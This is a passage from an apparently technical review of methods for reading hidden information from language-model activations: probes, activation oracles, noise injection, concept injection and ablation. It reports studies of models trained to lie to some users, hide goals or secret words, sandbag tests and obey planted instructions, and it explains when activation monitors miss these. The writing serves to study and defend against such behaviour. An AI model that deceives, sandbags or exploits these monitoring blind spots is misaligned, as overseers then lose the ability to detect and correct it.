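| The original probe, unchanged | The old direction no longer separates the cases | Along another direction in the same layer |
| A linear probe refitted at the same layer | The refit found no linear reader that works there | In that layer, in a nonlinear format |
| A nonlinear probe at the same layer | Probes of this type cannot recover it there with the data available | In a more complex format, in another layer or at another token |
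| A probe at another layer | The same holds for that layer | At tokens or in layers that nobody has read |
| A separate model that reads the input or output | The input or output does not reveal the variable to that model | In the first model's activations |

If a refitted linear probe succeeds where the original failed, the variable has probably moved to another direction. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the format has changed. If a separate model recovers the variable, that shows only that the input or output reveals it, not that the first model represents it. These tests could miss a variable that a network spreads over several layers or tokens, or stores in an interaction among many activations, and Fel and colleagues do not claim that the tests catch everything.

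### Birds and their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues applied these readers to a classifier that tells land birds from water birds. They pasted photographs of birds onto landscapes. In the 2,066 training images, every land bird was on land and every water bird was on water, so a classifier could label them all correctly from the background alone. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, the classifier was right on only 51.6% of the test images in its worst combination of bird and background, so it relied heavily on the background.

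The original probe was the difference between the average activations for the same 64 birds on water and on land. LEACE then equalised the two averages at layer 9 of the network. The original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98 because the way the activations varied together still encoded the background. Even when restricted to the two directions along which the activations varied most, a nonlinear probe scored 0.842.

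The refitted probe's AUROC of 0.59 is slightly too high to be chance, since random variation with 512 test images would move it only about 0.05 either side of 0.5. LEACE matches the averages exactly only on the data used to fit it, so a weak linear signal can remain on new images.

Within two layers, both linear probes could read the background again. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the network's nonlinear units turning the code back into a linear one. Attention could also contribute if the erasure covered only the token that summarises the image, because later layers could then collect the background again from the image patches. Either way, someone who had tested only linear probes at layer 9 would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost the background.

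The result was different at the last layer, where Fel and colleagues penalised the classifier for relying on the background and let the whole network adjust. With the most accurate versions of the penalty, the original probe's accuracy fell towards chance and a refitted nonlinear probe failed too. In one version, the average activations for land and water backgrounds also merged within each class of bird. The researchers interpreted this as true erasure. Only a small readout remained above this layer, and the nonlinear probe was more powerful than that readout, so the classifier should not have been able to use anything the probe could not find.

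The erasure may nevertheless have removed much of the information but not all of it. Fel and colleagues also tracked the probes during training with the penalty that merged the averages, and the refitted linear and nonlinear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 41% of cases at 0.84, compared with 90% at 0.98.

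### How often a linear refit is enough

In most of their experiments, Fel and colleagues did not need a nonlinear probe. The table shows three language-model experiments in which the original probe got worse during further training. The scores are AUROCs, except for the forbidden file, where they are balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over the two classes).

| What the probe detects | Original probe before training | Original probe after training | Refitted linear probe after training |
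|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when a user disputes a correct answer | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Opening a forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

The forbidden-file and harmfulness results are the worst cases. In other versions of the file experiment, the original probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90.

Some of the refitted scores come from easy tests. For the first row, the researchers wrote the replies from ten templates, such as "I stand corrected" and "I stand by my answer". The refitted probe may have learned to recognise these sentences rather than a general tendency to give in. In the forbidden-file test, the trained models read old transcripts in which the original model had opened the file. The probe could still tell forbidden from permitted actions in those transcripts, but this doesn't show how well it would detect the trained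 models' own decisions.

Fel and colleagues show that how far a variable's direction has moved can be a misleading guide to whether an old probe still works. In one harmfulness experiment, the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. As with the brain decoders, a probe with weights w separates the classes in proportion to w · d, where d is the difference between the class averages. Suppose w points along the original d, and training adds a component at right angles to w that is 1.2 times as long as the original d. Then d rotates by 50 degrees but w · d stays the same, so the probe works as well as before unless the noise changes.

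Refitting does not always restore the whole score. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted before a model was trained on coding tasks fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over that training, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The study does not attribute the recovered half to a change of direction and the other half to lost information, and some of the information could also remain in a nonlinear format. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports a larger recovery in image models that learned a series of tasks. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones restored most of the accuracy on the first task, so the models had mostly changed how they stored the information instead of deleting it. The study takes the remaining gap as a sign that some information was lost.

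### A truth probe with two possible meanings

With a score of 0.30 rather than 0.5, the harmfulness probe still separated harmful from safe answers to some extent, but ranked them the wrong way round. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a simple game that can produce much more extreme reversals. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial.

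| | Asked by an ally | Asked by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Correct letter if L means 0 and K means 1 | K | L |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is expected to be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial. A probe for the true bit and a probe for the prescribed answer are therefore trained on the same activations and labels, so fitting produces the same probe, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. More ally trials would not help, because the two labels would match on those too.

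The two meanings come apart on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Let S₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and S₀ its score on one whose true bit is 0. The AUROC for the truth is

A_truth = Pr(S₁ > S₀) + ½ Pr(S₁ = S₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative cases swap places:

A_prescribed = Pr(S₀ > S₁) + ½ Pr(S₁ = S₀)

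Adding the two gives

A_truth + A_prescribed = Pr(S₁ > S₀) + Pr(S₀ > S₁) + Pr(S₁ = S₀) = 1

because one of these three outcomes must occur. The result follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does. Jayabahu checked it at 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the sums differed from 1 only by rounding error.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model that had learned the game through rewards. It gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. Jayabahu fitted logistic probes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged 0.006 for the truth on new rival trials across three separately trained models. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone with only the first result might have concluded that the model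 had stopped representing the truth or had hidden it.

The ally-fitted probe's performance also depended on the layer. In the first of the three models, it still worked in the middle layers but fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 from layer 4 onwards.

The successful probe differs from the failed one by more than a reversed sign. In four similar models, the two probes' final-layer directions had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59, whereas a reversed copy would give −1. A reversed copy would also get ally trials wrong. The truth is the product of two factors, the prescribed answer and whether the user is an ally, so a linear probe given only those two factors could not read it for both kinds of user. The activations must therefore contain further information about the bit. However, Jayabahu did not keep the new probe's scores on held-out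 ally trials, so the experiment does not establish that one probe works for both kinds of user.

A probe fitted on ally trials does not always reverse on rival trials. Two models trained on the same game learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so they were wrong about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. The labels do not determine whether a probe tracks the truth or something else that fits them equally well, so what it tracks in a new situation depends on the activations.

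### What a score far below 0.5 means

A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 ranks almost every pair of trials in the wrong order, which is possible only if its scores depend strongly on the true bit. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.994. With about 150 rival trials in the test, a probe with no information would usually have an AUROC within 0.09 of 0.5. The low AUROC is therefore strong evidence that the activations contain information about the bit and that the researcher has misinterpreted the probe's output.

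The below-chance scores for unattended items in fMRI have the same explanation. *Current and future goals are represented in opposite patterns in object-selective cortex* (van Loon, Olmos-Solis and colleagues, 2018) found that the activity pattern for an object reversed depending on whether people had to look for it in the first or the second of two searches.

Reversing the harmfulness probe's scores would only raise its AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70, still well below the refitted probe's 0.83 to 0.87. An operator also needs labelled cases from the new situation to discover that the probe has reversed.

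Without such cases, the operator may get no warning. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a truth probe's reading differs from the model's answer. The true bit is 1, and the model tells a rival that it is 0. A probe that has learned the prescribed answer also reads 0, so the monitor raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm after an honest answer to an ally, so the absence of an alarm gives the operator no evidence about whether the model lied.

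A test that mixes two situations can also hide a reversal, as can training a decoder on attended and unattended items together. Suppose a probe reads the prescribed answer perfectly, and a researcher tests it as a truth probe on equal numbers of ally and rival trials. It is right on every ally trial and wrong on every rival trial. Half the trials with a true bit of 1 and half of those with a true bit of 0 therefore get a high score, so the overall AUROC is 0.5. A researcher who gets a chance-level result should check each situation separately before concluding that the activations contain no information.

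### Frozen and refitted probes that disagree

Refitting a probe for each new situation can create a reversal that an unchanged probe doesn't show. Jayabahu tested 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, without changing its weights. One probe was fitted on ally trials under a reference instruction and left unchanged for the other 14. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on the ally trials under each of those 14 instructions, and tested the new and unchanged probes on the same rival trials.

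The refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen one scored from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual test on new examples of the same kind could not have shown which one would fail.

The model's behaviour does not explain the spread either. It lied to rivals about equally often under two of the instructions, on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes for those instructions scored 0.998 and 0.080. The frozen probe indicates that the bit was readable along the same direction in both cases, though someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores might think that one instruction had made the model hide the truth.

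So a refitted probe may not be a stronger test than the original. A refit could always return the original direction, so the best possible refitted probe is at least as good. But fitting selects the probe that does best on the training examples. If those include only ally trials, refitting can replace a direction that works for rivals with one that doesn't. This was less of a problem for the refitted probes of Fel and colleagues, because their training examples included cases with and without the behaviour of interest.

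Keeping a probe frozen is not always better. Jayabahu also tested frozen probes on a version of the game in which the model has to infer the bit. On one Gemma model, a frozen probe scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Testing a frozen probe shows whether an existing monitor still works, which matters after a model update, while refitting shows whether new labelled data could produce a working one. Reporting both results makes it harder to mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

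### Whether the model computes and uses the bit

When the prompt states the secret bit, a successful probe might be decoding a copy of the prompt instead of something the model worked out. The version with an inferred bit tests this. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but the prompt never states this.

In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials stayed at chance for the inferred bit through layer 16, then rose to 1.000. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes already decoded perfectly which position held the larger number and which way the rule went. The model therefore seems to combine the two facts in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But it answered allies correctly only about three quarters of the time and lied to rivals on about half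 of the trials. Three attempts to train models by reward to play this version reliably also failed. So Jayabahu has not shown that a truth the model had to infer remains decodable when the model deceives reliably.

The comparison behind the scores of 0.006 and 1.000 also changed two things at once. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 training examples, about twice as many as the other probe, and half of them were labelled rival trials. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings. An operator whose model has never been caught lying may have no labelled lies to train on. Other researchers have reported average scores of 0.376 and 0.374 for deception probes, but Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity explains them.

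The study also did not show that the model uses what the better probe reads. Jayabahu pushed the activations along each probe's direction and counted how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. In the Gemma model instructed to deceive, this rate ranged from 16.1% to 92.9% along the ally-fitted direction, but only from 36.5% to 52.4% along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, even though the second direction read the truth more reliably. In the reward-trained Gemma model, pushing along that second direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

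Even the larger effect is hard to interpret, because a push of the same size on every trial may just make the model favour the answer 1. Jayabahu also deleted a probe's direction, and the model's behaviour did not change. But a newly fitted probe still recovered the bit perfectly from the edited activations, so the deletion had not removed the information, and the unchanged behaviour does not show whether the model needed it.

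## Perturbing language models to bring out stored information

Besides refitting a probe to the same activations, a researcher can disturb the model and look for the stored variable in its response. Neuroscientists used this approach when they flashed a bull's-eye at people who were remembering a grating.

A language-model version of that ping needs the same perturbation on every trial and a readout of known reliability. The trials should differ only in what the model has stored, and the perturbation must not supply the answer. Comparing these methods to pinging is an interpretation, since researchers developed them for other purposes, such as catching lies and uncovering secrets.

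| Method | What stays fixed | What differs between trials | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | The passage after the prompt | The prompt | Activations during the passage |
| Appended question | The question | Whether the model has just lied | A probe at the new tokens |
| Describing an activation | The question to the reader | The activation | The reader's written answer |
| Adding noise | The range of noise | Whether the model is withholding an ability | Test scores |
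| Injecting a concept | The question | The injected concept, if any | The model's report |

### Neutral text

The closest match to a bull's-eye is a passage unrelated to anything the model has stored. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave language models two different prompts followed by the same passage, which a person had written independently of both. Some pairs of prompts differed by one word, while others were unrelated sentences. Because the passage is identical, any difference in activations between the two runs must come from the prompts. Xiang compares the model to a black hole, which keeps almost no trace of the matter it formed from.

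The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. The difference therefore falls by a factor of 10 to 18 between token 16 and token 1,024, while the variation between passages stays about the same. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a decoder with an AUROC of 0.98 at token 16 would have an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.58 at token 1,024.

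So neutral text mostly fails to bring out the prompt, although the prompt's keys and values are still in the key-value cache. Early in training, Xiang could stop the decay by making the model attend more strongly to the prompt.

### Questions about the previous answer

Asking the model about the stored content is more likely to retrieve it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, appended a question such as "did you lie in the last message?", let the model answer yes or no, and trained a probe on the activations at that answer. The training examples came from models instructed to be honest or to lie about which country a city is in.

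They then tested the probe on 13 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden behaviour. These 13 also deny having the behaviour. For comparison, they ran a probe on the tokens of the original response, and a classifier that used the model's answers to 50 questions unrelated to the possible lie. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
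|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the original response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe at the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The unrelated questions are the most like a neutral ping, and they did worst on trained lies. Asking the direct question gave higher balanced accuracy than asking no question, but the same AUROC, so it did not help the probe rank lies above honest answers. Balanced accuracy was higher because the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, worked better on the new models when the direct question was asked.

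Part of the failure lay in the readers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts, and their probes read six layers and every token of the last exchange. They appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and used the difference:

contrast = score with "Yes." − score with "No."

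Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. They tested eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

In one test, two models gave identical denials of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which the wording can't explain. But the two models have different weights, so the probe might have detected some other effect of their training. Comparing two denials by the same model avoids this problem, but the questions then have to name different goals, so neither comparison varies only the stored belief.

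The question may contribute more to detection than the probe does. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how much more likely the model was to give the admitting reply than the denying one. This simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. A model's own answer isn't always this sensitive, though. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) found content in cached values that models did not fully read back when asked.

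The mathematics model shows how a perturbation can add the information it seems to reveal. The probe's AUROC on this model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the original low score may have been correct, because the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. The example could have brought out a stored belief or created a new one. When the example is present, the model's denial also contradicts the conversation, and the probe was trained on falsehoods of that kind.

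A question also brings out only what is active in the current context. Another of their models secretly promoted a cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, so an auditor who had asked only as a free user would have found almost nothing.

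### Models that describe activations

A researcher can also copy an activation into a different prompt and ask the model about it. Qin and colleagues took activations from family-tree problems, substituted them for the activations of dummy statements in a new prompt, and asked the model about the original family. They used dummy statements so that the text of the new prompt would not contain the answer.

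Patchscopes, a method from 2024, used a model to read activations without any training for the task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million examples. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model that answers written questions about activations. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the researchers change the activation h at each placeholder to

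h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation they want to read and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This gives every v the same strength relative to h. It also discards the length of v, so the oracle can't report anything that the model stores only in that length.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Although the oracle had no training on these models, it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. But every model contained a secret word, so the oracle's failure to identify one is weak evidence that there is none.

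A correct answer can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). If the model has just given a hint about the secret word, the oracle could recover the hint and guess the word from it, even if the activation doesn't encode the word itself.

An oracle can also learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that had learned the same secret-word game. One might expect an oracle trained on the "moon" model to become an expert on that model. The results were the opposite:

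| Oracle's training | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| On the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| On a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| On a model with the same secret word | 35% |

These rates are for models trained only on the game, and that training probably left a strong trace of the word. Karvonen's team used models whose training data also included a large share of ordinary chat. A plausible reason for the blind spot is that the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

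Linear probes could still identify the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that their probes on the game-playing models may have recognised which model the activations came from, and the same could be true here. But the first oracle's 94% shows that the activations contained enough information to name the word. Someone who had used only the specialised oracle would have wrongly attributed its failure to the model.

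*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that describes activations without needing a question. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). Training rewards a close match between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

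A close match doesn't guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, while linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can identify an activation without saying what information it contains. If the description doesn't mention deception, the reason may be only that the second model could rebuild the activation without the word.

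A description might also tell a researcher only what the model would have said if asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this by asking the model directly in 32 wordings. One of its tests is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

### Adding noise to models that withhold abilities

A model may withhold an ability instead of a fact, as when it sandbags, or deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added small random numbers to the weights of such models, and their scores went up. Random numbers don't contain the answers, so a large gain has to come from abilities the model already had.

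The study tried 100 noise strengths with five random draws each, producing 500 noisy copies of a model. The best of 500 copies will look better than the original by luck alone. On a 1,000-question test with a true accuracy of 50%, the best of 500 independent scores would typically be about 5 percentage points too high. The study therefore compared the gains with those of models that were not sandbagging. Depending on the model, between 61% and 100% of single trials produced a larger gain than any in the comparison models.

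If the comparison models never produce such a gain, one failed trial on the least responsive model would multiply the odds of sandbagging by about 0.39. This evidence is useful but far from conclusive, and more trials help only if their failures are independent. The study also tested models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Noise improved their scores without the password but never with it, which suggests that the noise disrupted the withholding.

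A higher score doesn't always reveal a hidden ability. Suppose a model sandbags by always choosing a wrong option out of four. It scores 0%, and noise that reduces it to guessing would raise the score to 25%. Only a score clearly above 25% shows that the noisy model can solve the problems. (The original 0% is informative too, because a model that didn't recognise the right answers would sometimes choose them by accident.)

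### Injecting a known concept

In concept injection, researchers add an activation pattern for a known concept to a model and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know what a correct report would be, so they can test how well the model's self-reports work as a readout.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes tell whether a concept has been injected, and then name it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about capital letters before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. According to the study, the model may have made up the other details in such reports.

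*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to a memory test. The researchers inject a concept into earlier messages and ask about it afterwards. If the injection has stopped by then, it can affect the answer only through the key-value cache.

The prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injection. A model that always answers yes would detect every injection but be right only half the time, so researchers need trials without an injection to interpret a yes. An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes a condition in which the model reads a transcript of another model's trial and judges whether that model received an injection. If it says yes there too, it isn't reporting on its own state. In another condition, the concept word appears in the conversation, so the model could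 get it from the text without access to its activations.

According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report injected pain states. One version of the question included five descriptions in random order and a note that researchers might or might not have altered the model's activations. The models may have held the injected state without being able to report it, or the injection may never have produced anything like pain. A model that reliably reports injected concepts might still miss naturally arising ones if it stores them in a different form.

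### Effects that do not depend on the content

A perturbation can change the output for reasons unrelated to the stored variable. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this with multiple-choice questions that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In three models, this cue made the model choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models nevertheless used the cue to produce their explanations.

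In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Changing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction did. That difference does not by itself show that the explanation used the cue. Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction in the same way but with the cue labels scrambled, so that it could not represent the cue, and it produced 61% to 76% of the same effect.

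Let Δ(I_C) be the effect of the intervention on the cue and Δ(I₀) the effect of the matched control. Eftekharizadeh counts only

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

as evidence about the cue. In this case, that leaves between 24% and 39% of the original effect, which was not enough to establish that the explanation used the cue. A comparison with random directions alone would have missed the problem, because a fitted direction also captures general features of the activations that affect the output.

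The reanalysis of the grating experiments attributed the improved decoding after visual pings to a general drop in noise or a boost to an active code. Likewise, a probe that starts working after a language model is asked a question may be reading a signal that was already present but too weak to decode. The model may also have worked out the variable only because of the question. Decoding the variable at the new tokens therefore shows that the model could produce it when asked, but not that it had done so before the question.

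### When an intervention changes nothing

When an intervention has no effect, researchers need a test showing that it could have had one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) included such a test in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, which studies whether a model has already chosen its answer while it is still discussing the alternatives in its chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering.

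A probe was applied to Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. It predicted the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, where guessing would give 18.6%. A sensitivity test added a signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe then reached 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. So any natural signal in the same direction was probably weaker than a thirtieth of the added one, though a natural signal in another direction could be much stronger.

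Han and colleagues next tried to establish what information the model uses by pushing its activations towards a different candidate. They first tested this at the point where the model writes its answer, where a working intervention should have had a clear effect, but it changed none of 400 answers. The same kind of push at other positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the software was working. They declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion from it.

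An intervention can also affect a model without changing its text. Suppose a model scores answer B at 5 and answer C at 2, and always writes the answer with the higher score. An intervention that raises C's score to 4.9 almost changes the answer, but the model still writes B. Eftekharizadeh therefore also measures the model's probabilities, which can reveal such shifts.

A stronger intervention did change the text. Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation at one layer with the activation from just before the model named another candidate. The model then named that candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. They note that this is close to what one would expect, since the activation before a name must contain what the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an intervention.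 They do not conclude that the effect on the answer was negligible, because they had not set a threshold for this in advance.

Han and colleagues' attempt to compare tasks failed earlier, during training. Two probes for the next name finished with a larger error on the training data than they had started with. The researchers did not count this as a null result, because a probe that hasn't learned anything is not evidence that the activations lack information.

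Eftekharizadeh states the general rule that a negative result supports only "not established". The result applies only to the intervention, place, strength and measure that the researcher tried, and the model may use the variable by another route. The rule is right that a single failed experiment doesn't prove absence, but a failure is still some evidence of absence if the procedure would probably have succeeded had the information been present. An intervention that changes 0 of 400 answers in its apparatus check probably would have failed even if the information were present, so its failure is little evidence of absence.

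### Deleting a probe's direction

Researchers often test whether a model needs a variable by deleting the direction that a probe uses to read it. This is called ablation. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

and the original probe can no longer read anything from it. If the model still performs its task, it is tempting to conclude that it didn't need the variable.

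*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a model's performance after a deletion doesn't establish whether the model depends on a variable or whether that variable is still available. Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. Performance will not change if the model uses the second copy, however much it depends on y, and will collapse if the model uses the first, even though y is still available.

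Jiang tested this in small networks that tracked a running state, such as how deeply brackets were nested or whether a string had an odd number of ones so far. In a transformer that tracked brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the deletion and 1.000 after refitting. In a Mamba network that tracked whether the count of ones was odd or even, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across 60 trained networks, 58 refitted probes came within 0.02 of their original accuracy. Jayabahu's refitted truth probes also recovered the secret bit after a deletion, so the problem isn't limited to small networks.

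A more thorough method deletes a direction, refits the probe, deletes the new direction, and repeats until no linear probe works. Jiang compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the variable look unnecessary. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions removed at most 3.9%. The single deletion had little effect only because it had not removed the variable.

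Repeated deletion has limits too. In most of these networks, a new probe still did better than chance after 100 of the 128 possible directions were deleted. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions also did serious damage, so Jiang compared the methods at 32 directions. A nonlinear code could survive even if every linear probe failed.

After repeated deletion had removed 23 directions from the last layer of one Mamba network, a new probe to tell odd from even scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Jiang describes the variable as linearly undecodable there. But if only normalisation and a linear output map follow the last layer, as is usual, an almost linear readout of the variable must have survived the deletion, and the new probe failed to find it.

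## How often activation monitors miss what they are built to detect

A researcher can refit a failed probe and run interventions, but an operator usually has only a score and a threshold. To interpret a missing alarm, the operator needs to know how often the monitor detects its target at that threshold. Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, which doesn't determine this rate.

### How the threshold is chosen

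An operator chooses the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of harmless cases kept apart from the probe's training and from the final test. Gao sorts these cases by score and places the threshold at one of the highest scores. Suppose the operator wants to be 95% sure that the monitor will flag at most 5% of new harmless cases, and uses the highest of m calibration scores as the threshold. The plan fails only if all m scores happen to lie below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. The operator therefore needs

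0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

or at least 59 cases. A limit of 10% takes 29 cases, and a limit of 1% takes 299. With more cases, the operator can use a lower score, such as the second highest of 100 or the twelfth highest of 372.

The operator sets the threshold using only harmless cases, to limit false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. Suppose a monitor flags scores above its threshold. Of 100 harmless cases, 90 score 1 and ten score 9, while every harmful case scores 5. A harmful case outranks a harmless one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. To flag at most 5% of harmless cases, the operator has to set the threshold to at least 9, and the monitor misses every harmful case. If the limit were 10%, the operator could lower the threshold to 4, and the monitor would detect them all.

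### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

Gao found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions. The monitor read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after such an instruction and predicted whether the agent would obey it. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. With its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would catch about 64% of positives at a 5% false-alarm rate.

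A true sensitivity of s would produce 38 misses in a row with probability (1 − s)³⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 0.076

The probe's sensitivity is probably below 7.6%, provided the cases are independent and typical of those the monitor will encounter. The probe also raised no false alarms, so even if its sensitivity were 7.6%, a negative result would multiply the odds that the target is present by 0.92, lowering a 10% prior probability only to 9.3%.

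This is the starkest result in the study, but it comes from a probe that Gao had designated as secondary. The primary probe, which read only the last token of the request, detected two of the 38 cases. The test also had fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had set as a minimum, though two more would hardly change the bound.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at the 5% limit | Detected at the 10% limit | False alarms at the 10% limit |
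|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts (Models Under Pressure) | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals by Llama-3.2-3B (LASR) | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Obeying planted instructions (AgentDojo), last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Obeying planted instructions (AgentDojo), average activation | 0.922, single attempts | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Failures of a web agent (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

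The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with features of the text. About a fifth of the refusal requests also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that did not, the monitor still detected 70.7% at the 5% limit.

Too few calibration cases can also reduce sensitivity. For high-stakes prompts, Gao had only 69 harmless calibration cases, so the 5% limit required setting the threshold at the highest of their scores. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of harmless test cases. With more calibration data, Gao could probably have lowered the threshold and detected more. The web-agent benchmark provided only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for either limit, so Gao's rule set the threshold at infinity. At that threshold the monitor never flags anything, so the absence of a flag provides no evidence.

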